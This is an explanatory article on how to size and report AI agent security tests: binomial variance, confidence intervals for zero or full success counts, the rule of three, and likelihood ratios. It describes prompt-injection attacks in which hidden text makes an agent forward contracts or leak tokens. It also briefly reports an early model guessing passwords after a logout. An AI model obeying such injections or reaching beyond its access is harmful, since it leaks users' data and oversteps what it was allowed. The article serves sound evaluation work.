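# Sample sizes and reporting in AI agent security evaluations when successes are rare or nearly certain

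## Trials, conditions and success rates in agent security tests

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in several steps on a user's behalf. In a security test, evaluators put an agent into a simulated workplace, expose it to an attack or a temptation, and count how often it does something it should not. They usually report the result as a percentage. The reliability of that percentage depends on how many times they ran the test, and a rate close to 0 or 100 percent requires a very different number of runs than one in the middle.

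Much of this testing concerns prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions into material the agent will read during its work (a web page, a file, an email), and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking. Each test case in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task, and a run counts as a hijack if the agent completes the injection task.

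Other tests have no attacker and give the agent a job in which it could exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with the model, covers whether the model stays within its authorized scope. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a case from internal use in which an early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout.

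### An email agent with and without a filter

The example used from here on, including its numbers, is invented. A company has an agent that reads an employee's mail. The employee asks it for a summary of the morning's messages. One message looks like a supplier's invoice but contains hidden instructions to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The evaluators test the agent as it is, then with a filter that screens incoming mail for embedded instructions. After each run, a script checks the outgoing mail and records a yes if the contract went to the outside address and a no if it didn't.

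Each scored observation of this kind is a *trial*. A *condition* is a combination of model, attack, defence and settings with its own reported success rate. The two conditions here are filter off and filter on. A *scenario* is one distinct task or attack setting, such as the fake invoice or a meeting invitation that asks the agent to share a calendar. "200 trials" may mean 200 scenarios run once each or one scenario run 200 times. Repeating one scenario gives much weaker evidence about email in general.

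The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack, or the unwanted action, succeeded. It depends on the *attempt budget*, written k, the number of tries an attacker gets before the evaluators score the trial. Suppose the attacker gets ten tries at each of 20 email scenarios with the filter on, and four tries succeed, all in two of the scenarios. The success rate can correctly be reported as 4 out of 200, or 2%, if each try is scored separately (k = 1), or as 2 out of 20, or 10%, if each scenario is scored as a whole (k = 10).

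Anthropic reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 both per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). In early CAISI tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate across five injection tasks similarly rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts (k) it is based on.

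A success rate is also hard to interpret without a description of how trials were scored. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a trial is a success if a target string appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes; text in the agent's reply does not count. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses the deterministic checks built into AgentDojo, a public test framework. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues score each attempt between 0 and 1 by how closely the agent's tool call matches the attacker's target, and count only scores above 0.99 as successes.

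A loose success criterion can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts to talk chat models out of refusing harmful requests. One attack, which translated the request into a less common language, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when the scorer just checked that the response contained no refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when a second model judged whether the answer was useful. On one of the models, 31 of 50 responses only translated the request back into English.

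### Why identical runs end differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token. Even then, runs are not repeatable in practice. Willison (2025) quotes a paper that attributes this to servers handling requests in batches, whose size varies with how busy the server is. This can shift the computed probabilities very slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is likeliest.

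An agent then builds on whatever it has just written. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software bugs and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then pursued different solutions. Even at temperature 0, one model's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% between runs. The test setup adds variation too. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list ambiguous task wording, tool errors, slow or rate-limited services, retry and timeout rules, and scorers that match answers loosely. The email agent, for example, might hit a timeout, reopen the inbox and never reach the invoice.

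A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on the same task in two runs. Totals over many tasks vary less. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attack cases three times and found the overall attack success rate fairly stable. In 27 of 30 categories, the number of successful cases varied by at most one, but this is weak evidence of stability because each category had only about two cases.

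### The binomial model

The standard way to describe all this is to suppose that each condition has a true rate p, the share of successes that an endless series of trials would give. The evaluators run n trials and see X successes. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick which x of the n trials succeed. The natural estimate of p is X/n. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and a single trial has mean p and variance p − p², which is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n, so the estimate has

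variance = p(1 − p)/n

and its square root, the standard error, is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth.

This rests on four assumptions: every trial ends in a yes or a no, the evaluators fixed n without looking at the results, p is the same in every trial, and no trial influences another. Keeping trials independent takes some engineering. If the email agent keeps notes between runs, a suspicious invoice in the first trial may make it more cautious in the second. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a study of injections against reasoning agents, used a new container (an isolated software environment) for each of its 1,200 runs so that nothing could carry over between them.

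A constant p is harder to arrange, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which generates injections automatically, therefore treats its outcomes as Poisson-binomial, meaning that each scenario has its own success probability. For a fixed set of scenarios, each run once per pass, this makes the overall rate vary less between passes than the binomial formula predicts. If attacks always succeed in half the scenarios and never in the other half, every pass gives exactly 50%. The coding data of Bjarnason and colleagues show a smaller effect. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% over ten passes of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation between passes of 1.1 points, compared with the roughly 2.2 that the binomial formula predicts. The lower variation applies only to claims about those same 500 tasks, because a new set of tasks would add variation of its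 own.

### Largest in the middle, zero at the ends

The quantity p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)². It is therefore largest at p = 50% and falls away symmetrically to nothing at 0% and 100%. With 100 trials per condition:

| True rate | p(1 − p) | Standard error | Standard error relative to the rarer outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.0 points | 10% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 4.0 points | 20% |
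| 5% or 95% | 0.0475 | 2.2 points | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 point | about 100% |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Conditions with success rates near 0% or 100% look easy to measure in the third column but hard to measure in the fourth. At a true rate of 1%, the typical error is as large as the rate itself.

Suppose the true success rates for attacks on the email agent are 40% with the filter off and 1% with it on, and the evaluators run 20 trials of each. With the filter off, they see perhaps eight successes, and the standard error is 11 points. That is imprecise but enough to show that the unprotected agent is unsafe. With the filter on, they will most likely see no successes. Because they don't know the true rate, they put the observed rate of zero into the formula and get a standard error of exactly zero, which wrongly implies that 20 trials leave no uncertainty.

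Twenty trials without a successful attack do not show that the attack never works. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials is 0.99^20, or 82%. If the rate is 5%, the chance is still 36%. A company that receives 5,000 such emails a year would lose about 50 contracts at the first rate and 250 at the second. The condition that looks most precise after a few trials can be one where a successful attack is possible but has not yet been observed. An evaluator who allocated trials by standard error alone would run the next hundred on the unfiltered agent, where the result is already clear.

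Very low attack success rates are now common in published results. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that injections carried over from a public red-teaming competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also show that a stronger automated attacker still gets through, so a low rate depends on the attack as well as the model. *Learning to Inject* reports a 0.00% success rate for each of two attack templates against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on 144 trials per template, and gives each rate an interval with an upper bound of 2.60%.

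### Which outcome counts as success

An attack success rate of 1% and a defence success rate of 99% describe the same result. Kurakin and colleagues compute an attack resistance rate and define the attack success rate as 100% minus that rate. Anthropic's system card has tables of refusal rates, where higher is better, a few pages away from tables of attack success, where lower is better. Whether a result is near 0% or near 100% may therefore depend only on which outcome the evaluators coded as 1. The variance is the same either way, since swapping p and 1 − p leaves p(1 − p) unchanged.

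How large a change looks depends on whether the defender's or the attacker's success rate is reported. OpenAI reports that the defender success rate on indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, an increase of under four percentage points. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* had given the attack success rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77%, which is equivalent to a defender success rate of 96.23%. Measured as attack success, the rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold drop.

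Here, the *event* means the rarer of the two outcomes. With the filter on, the event is a forwarded contract. If the unfiltered agent obeyed the hidden text in 99 trials out of 100, the event would be the one refusal. The event rate would be equally hard to measure in relative terms in both conditions, but few people would need to know precisely how often an undefended agent refuses.

### What a trial costs

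The obvious remedy is to run more trials, but they are expensive because each one is a long chain of model calls and tool calls. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for their 60,000 runs, about 426,000 per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each, and estimates that eight repeats of everything would bring the total to roughly $320,000. Costs vary widely, and one pass of one agent through GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829.

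Human time is often the tighter limit. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, a person read all 1,200 transcripts to decide whether the attack had succeeded, which would take 100 hours at an assumed five minutes each. Automatic scoring is much faster, but its mistakes matter most when events are rare. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs of the email agent and the true attack rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 trials, it will report about ten false successes for every real one. Checking the flagged transcripts by hand takes about an hour, but finding a real success that the scorer missed means reading the other 990.

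The number of conditions also multiplies with each factor tested. Three models, five attacks and four defences make 60 conditions. At $1.84 a run, 1,000 trials of each would cost about $110,000, excluding transcript review. Twenty trials of each would cost about $2,200, but a condition with a true success rate of 1% would show no successes about four times out of five.

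## What few or no successes say about the true rate

If the filtered email agent leaks nothing in 20 trials, a true leak rate of 1% or 5% is still quite possible, while a true rate of 50% would produce that result only about once in a million studies. The highest rate that 20 trials without a leak cannot rule out is somewhere between 5% and 50%. Evaluators can calculate it with a confidence interval, but they need a formula that works when no leaks are observed, and the best-known formula does not.

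### The textbook interval at 0 of n

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true rate in 95% of cases. Introductory courses teach this version:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

p̂ ("p-hat") is the observed rate X/n, and the square root is the standard error with p̂ in place of the unknown true rate. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of independent trials follows a bell curve more closely as the number of trials grows.

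At 0 of 20, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as it would at 0 of 5 or 0 of 5,000. At 20 of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%. At 1 of 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a rate can't be negative.

These failures are common when events are rare. At a true rate of 1%, 82% of 20-trial studies have no successes, and their intervals contain only zero. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate in just 18% of studies, and in only 63% even with 100 trials.

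### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

Edwin Wilson published a repair in 1927. The textbook formula computes one standard error, from the observed rate. Wilson's method goes through every candidate value p of the true rate and uses the standard error that p itself implies. A candidate stays in the interval if

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

With 20 trials, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of 4.9 points. An observed rate of 0% is about one standard error away, so 5% stays in. A true rate of 20% has a standard error of 8.9 points, which puts zero 2.2 standard errors away, so 20% drops out. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

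[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

When no trial succeeds (p̂ = 0), the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 20 trials, the upper limit is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%.

Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, does without the bell curve and uses the binomial distribution directly. After x successes, the two limits solve

P(X ≥ x) = 0.025 at the lower limit, and P(X ≤ x) = 0.025 at the upper limit.

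If the true rate were above the upper limit, a result with this few successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For 0 of 20, the chance of a result this low is (1 − p)^20, and setting it equal to 0.025 gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/20), or 16.8%. The lower limit is 0 because even a rate of 0 is consistent with seeing no successes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a setting in which a language model produced no harmful samples and the paper's method returned only the trivial lower bound of zero. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee usually makes the interval somewhat wider than necessary.

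A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. After no successes in 20 attempts, evaluators often care only about how high the rate might be, so they can allow the full 5% on that side. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives a one-sided upper bound of 13.9%, compared with 16.8% for the two-sided interval. The difference comes entirely from this choice, so an upper bound is hard to interpret unless evaluators state whether it is one-sided.

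The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluators believed about the true rate before the test, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, the updated distribution (the posterior) after x successes in n trials is

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

For 0 of 20, the posterior is Beta(1, 21), and the probability that the true rate exceeds some value c is (1 − c)^21. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end gives a 95% credible interval from 0.1% to 16.1%. The lower limit is above zero only because the interval cuts both ends, since 20 trials without a success provide no evidence that the attack can ever work. Cutting 5% from just the upper end gives an upper bound of 13.3%.

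Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying within a 95% credible interval, a statement that a confidence interval does not support. The prior matters when data are scarce. On the same 20 trials, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0% and 100%, lowers the upper limit from 16.1% to 11.7%.

| Method (two-sided, 95%) | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
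| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The last column mirrors the first. If the unfiltered agent obeys the hidden text in 20 of 20 trials, the one-sided exact lower bound on its true rate is 86.1%. The same bound applies to the block rate of a filter that blocks 20 of 20 attacks, so a vendor could truthfully advertise "100% blocked" for a filter that lets through about one attack in seven.

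### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). They repeated this five times. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

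The textbook interval contained the true rate less often than its stated confidence at all four sample sizes. With 100 trials, the 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did so less often with fewer trials. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials thousands of times to see how much the average moves, failed in a similar way. If all 20 trials are failures, every resample is also 20 failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the textbook interval. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their stated confidence even in very small datasets. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary and contained the true rate more often than their stated confidence.

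Bowyer and colleagues found the same problems in real data when they recomputed intervals for a LangChain tool-use test with 20 tasks. The test asks a model to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. The textbook interval had zero width for some models and extended past the possible range for others. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and decline to name a sample size at which the textbook formula becomes safe.

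The main experiment provides less evidence about security tests with very low rates, because only about one in fifty of its true rates fell below 2%. A further check used fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, so the rarer outcome still had a rate of at least 5%. Closer to zero, a method with good average coverage can still perform poorly at particular rates. With 20 trials and a true rate of 0.8%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate in 85% of studies and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 99%. The Wilson interval misses when one success occurs, because its lower limit is then 0.9%. That error makes the agent look slightly less secure than it is, which is safer than the reverse. For an upper bound on a rare attack, the exact Clopper-Pearson method is a sensible default because its coverage guarantee holds whatever the true rate is.

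### Conditions with 20 trials in practice

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) reports conditions with success rates at the extremes. An agent summarizes a web page while holding a secret token, which is invented so that nothing real can leak. Each trial pairs a clean page with a poisoned one, which contains an injection meant to make the agent send the token to an outside address. A trial counts as a success only if the agent keeps the token on the clean page and leaks it on the poisoned page.

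The base test tried ten kinds of injection on each of three models, with 20 trials per combination. The attack success rate was 0% in 25 of the 30 conditions and 100% in one. The textbook formula would have given all 26 a confidence interval of zero width. Rahman and Kim used Wilson intervals, but in this table they reported them only for each model's combined result. GPT-4o leaked in none of its 200 trials, which gives an interval from 0% to 1.9%. For a single condition with no successes in 20 trials, the Wilson upper limit is 16.1%.

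The combined figure is an average over the ten kinds of injection. If one kind worked 15% of the time and the other nine never worked, the average would be 1.5%, well within the interval. An attacker who found that kind would succeed 15% of the time.

A second test kept the attacker's goal but changed the wording. One page presented the token as a checksum that the agent had to append, and another presented it as a required configuration value. GPT-4o leaked the token in 20 of 20 trials on each page. Across eight wordings, including the plain version, it leaked the token in 64 of 160 trials (40%). The base test's upper limit of 1.9% was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the ten injections in that test.

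The conditions at 100% have the same weakness. The checksum page succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, which gives a Wilson lower limit of 83.9%. Rahman and Kim then wrote five paraphrases of the page and ran each ten times. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%, far below the lower limit, so the interval was valid only for the original page and not for checksum injections in general. If an attacker tries several paraphrases, the chance that at least one works rises from 52% with one paraphrase to 82% with two and 96% with three.

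Some of the paper's zero-success results come from more trials. All 48 valid attempts against the ChatGPT product, as opposed to the model behind it, failed, which gives an upper limit of 7.4%. Thirteen newly invented framings, run ten times each, produced no leaks in 130 trials, which gives an upper limit of 2.9%. But if the claim is about newly invented framings in general, the sample size is closer to 13 than to 130, and the exact one-sided bound for 0 of 13 is 20.6%. Four of the same ideas produced leaks in 10 of 40 trials once Rahman and Kim moved them into the page template that had already worked.

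Twenty trials per model can be enough to show a difference in success rates when that difference is large. To check that a published defence called SecAlign was working in their setup, Rahman and Kim tried an ordinary injection that told the model to print a fixed phrase. The undefended model complied in all 20 trials and the defended model in none. The Wilson intervals for the two rates are far apart, at 83.9% to 100% and 0% to 16.1%.

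The paper also reports zeros that follow from a defense's design rather than from sampling. A rule that blocks every message to an unapproved address stops these leaks if its code is correct, though more trials can expose a bug. The email agent's filter, by contrast, has to recognize embedded instructions, and only trials can show how often it fails.

Rahman and Kim caution that Wilson intervals cover only random variation between trials. The same GPT-4o configuration leaked in 51 of 160 trials (31.9%) in one run and 64 of 160 (40.0%) in another. These rates differ by about 8 percentage points. Rahman and Kim describe the swing as about 13 points, but that is the difference in counts.

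### The rule of three

For a clean result, the one-sided bound reduces to a formula simple enough for mental arithmetic. The upper bound is the rate at which n trials without an event would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an event never occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n. For 20 trials, this approximation gives 15%, while the exact value is 13.9%. For 200 trials, both round to 1.5%. The approximation is always higher than the exact value, so it never makes an agent look safer than the exact formula would.

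The rule comes from medicine, where researchers must decide what to conclude about a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who presented it in a 1983 article on "interpreting zero numerators". They made it widely known but may not have invented it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

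Other confidence levels only change the constant. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a general formula because an early safety study may call for a level other than 95%. The exact version is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. A 99% bound is about 4.6/n, and a 90% bound is about 2.3/n.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound when there are a few successes. With one success in n trials, the bound is the true rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing at most one success, about 4.7/n. The bound is about 6.3/n for two successes and about 7.8/n for three. In 200 trials of the filtered email agent, a single leaked contract would raise the estimate from 0% to 0.5% and the upper bound from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

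If none of 20 attacks succeeds, 3/n gives an upper bound of roughly 15% on the true success rate. The data start to rule out rates above that, but 15% is not an estimate of the rate itself. The drug-safety review warns against using 3/n to estimate frequency, because this can make a side effect that was never observed look more common than it is.

Readers need to know both n and the method of detection to interpret the bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who see a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. For the email agent, thoroughness depends on the script that checks outgoing mail. If the script catches only 80% of real leaks, a result of 0 in 300 gives an upper bound of 1% for the rate of detected leaks and 1.25% for the rate of all leaks.

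Published tables often omit the number of trials. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to resist injections, has a results table that lists several attack success rates of 0% without trial counts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% reported without a denominator or rounding convention may be a rounded figure rather than an exact zero. Sometimes a reader can work out the denominator. In the rows for a web-navigation test called WASP, the attack rates are 1.2%, 2.4%, 6.0%, 7.1% and 20.2%, which are all multiples of 1/84 after rounding. The reported fall in completed attacks from 2.4% to 0% is therefore probably a fall from two cases to none. With 84 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.6% for the defended model, which is higher than the rate observed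 without the defence. The other tests in the table provide much stronger evidence that the defence works. On one of them, attack success fell from 95.7% to 0.5%.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper bound shows which success rates remain possible, but not how much more confident anyone should be that the agent is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures that change in confidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. Its examples concern chat models that answer harmful prompts, but the mathematics applies to any count of rare events.

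Kaur compares two possible harm rates, an elevated one, p_u, and an acceptable one half as large. For a clean result on n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_u/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by the ratio Λ₀ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio well below 1 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If the true rate is an elevated 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful outputs, and the chance of seeing none is 0.5%. If the true rate is an acceptable 0.5%, the chance of seeing none is 7.4%. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.073, so a tester who began with even odds between the two rates and saw no harmful outputs should lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to about 7%.

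If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, the expected numbers of successes are about a half and a quarter. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the elevated rate and 77% at the acceptable one. The ratio of the first chance to the second is also 0.77, so the same clean result lowers a tester's probability that the rate is elevated only from 50% to 44%.

A single harmful output in 520 prompts has its own ratio:

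Λ₁ = 2 · [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_u/2)]^(n − 1)

The factor of 2 comes from the failure, which is twice as likely at the elevated rate. The rest comes from the 519 prompts that produced no harm.

| Elevated rate | Expected harms in 520 | Odds multiplied by, after a clean result | Odds multiplied by, after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
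| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

As harm gets rarer, the effect of a clean result on the odds shrinks toward zero, while one failure comes closer to doubling them. Kaur calculates the rate at which the two are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. For small rates, a clean result multiplies the odds by about e^(−a), where a = n · p_u/2, and one failure multiplies them by about 2e^(−a). The two are equally strong when a = ln 2 − a, which gives p_u = (ln 2)/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

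Above the crossing rate, a result with no failures is stronger evidence than one failure. Above twice that rate (0.27%), even one failure favours the *safer* hypothesis, because an agent with the elevated rate should have failed more often (see the first two rows of the table). Kaur's statement that a clean result at 1% carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm therefore compares two results that both favour the safer hypothesis.

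This result depends on which hypotheses are compared, and a security team may have a different question. If the filtered email agent leaks a contract once in 520 trials, that is evidence for a leak rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but it also proves that the attack can work. Kaur separately considers whether a system is capable of the harmful behaviour at all. A reproduced failure nearly settles that question, leaving only the chance that it was a false alarm. If the behaviour is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the system is incapable of it.

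### The boundary of feasible testing

Kaur next asks when testing stops being worthwhile. Let N be the largest number of trials anyone could afford and τ (tau) the likelihood ratio that a clean result must reach to count as useful evidence. With the acceptable rate still at half the elevated one, the lowest elevated rate for which this is possible is roughly

p_min ≈ −2 · ln τ / N

For N = 100,000 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, even 100,000 trials with no observed harm cannot halve the odds of elevated risk. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging tests for harms this rare and use other kinds of evidence.

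The boundary depends heavily on what a trial costs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $1.84 per run, 100,000 trials of one condition would cost $184,000. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 trials has a boundary of about 0.14%. With 20 trials, as in each of Rahman and Kim's conditions, the exact formula gives a boundary of 6.6%, so a clean result halves the odds only if the elevated rate is at least that high.

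The threshold τ is also a choice, though Kaur gives a way to derive it. It equals 1/(prior odds of elevated risk × R), where R is how many times worse it is to approve a system wrongly than to delay one unnecessarily. A regulator who starts from even odds and sets R at 100 needs τ = 0.01. With 100,000 trials, that raises the boundary to about 0.009%.

A test below the boundary can't certify a rate, but it still gives an upper bound. For example, zero successes in 520 attempts limits the rate to 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. That result can't distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000.

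A better attack can move the boundary much further than extra trials. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chances that a complete attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. In an invented example where these chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by one ninth. Matching that with fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 clean trials. But if the chances are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than that single one. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough; the attack must also fail against acceptable ones. Measuring this requires reference systems known to be vulnerable and others known to be acceptable, and the acceptable ones are hard to find.

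### Independent trials and a representative test set

All of these formulas, from Wilson's to Kaur's, treat the trials as independent. When trials are related, a result of no successes is less informative. Suppose the 520 prompts were 26 ideas with 20 paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of an idea always succeeded or failed together. The tester would have 26 observations, and the one-sided upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 10.9%. Real paraphrases are less closely related, but Kaur shows that any positive correlation makes a result of no successes more likely and therefore weaker evidence of a low rate. In the extreme case of an attack campaign, an expert who sends 100 probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

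The meaning of a rate also depends on what is counted. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. The exact 95% interval for 4 of 328 is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts had a problem, so the interval applies to prompts. The published numbers are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

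Representativeness is the harder assumption, because running more trials doesn't make the test inputs more like real ones. A test that finds no harm limits the harm rate only for inputs like those tested. If the inputs in real use differ, the harm rate there could be anything, unless there is a separate reason to believe the two are related. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chat users. The test prompts had a text similarity score of 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the user queries. Kaur acknowledges that this evidence is limited, because test attacks should differ from ordinary users' queries. Kaur knows of no large published dataset of real attacks that would allow a better comparison.

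Rahman and Kim's results are more direct evidence on this point. GPT-4o went from 0 leaks in 200 trials to 64 in 160 when only the wording of the injected page changed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for multi-step agents, similarly warns that its certificates hold only under assumptions about modelling and transfer to other settings, and that audits do not test those assumptions.

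These objections weaken one of Kaur's conclusions more than the other. Readers can check the likelihood ratios with a calculator, and Kaur claims no new mathematics. The harm rates are assumed, not measured on particular systems, so the paper does not show which real harms lie below the boundary. Observing no harm on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a 1% harm rate only if the trials are independent and the prompts are representative. The conclusion that 520 trials cannot distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate holds even without those assumptions, because dependent trials and unrepresentative prompts both make a result with no harms weaker evidence than the formulas suggest.

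## How many trials each condition needs

Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean prompts, so 520 are more than enough. But Kaur calculates that each model needs about 4,670 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is only 22.6%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an example in which an agent tries each of four milestones in a dangerous task ten times and always fails. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the beginning, these 40 failures support the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 milestone attempts. If the agent would keep its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

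The table gives the number of trials needed for four goals, all at 95% confidence. The last column also assumes 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

| Rate | Estimate it to within 5 points | Estimate it to within half its value | Rule it out with no events | Detect that it has halved (trials in each condition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 16 | 5 | 55 |
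| 10% | 139 | 139 | 29 | 432 |
| 1% | 16 | 1,522 | 299 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 15,352 | 2,995 | 47,050 |

For rates near 100%, the rarer outcome determines the row. An attack that succeeds 99% of the time belongs in the 1% row.

### Margins in points and margins relative to the rate

The textbook 95% interval has a margin m of 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. Solving for n gives

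n = z² · p(1 − p)/m², with z = 1.96

At a true rate of 50%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.0025, which rounds up to 385 trials. The formula gives the most trials to conditions with rates near 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, so an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can plan for 385 and will have enough.

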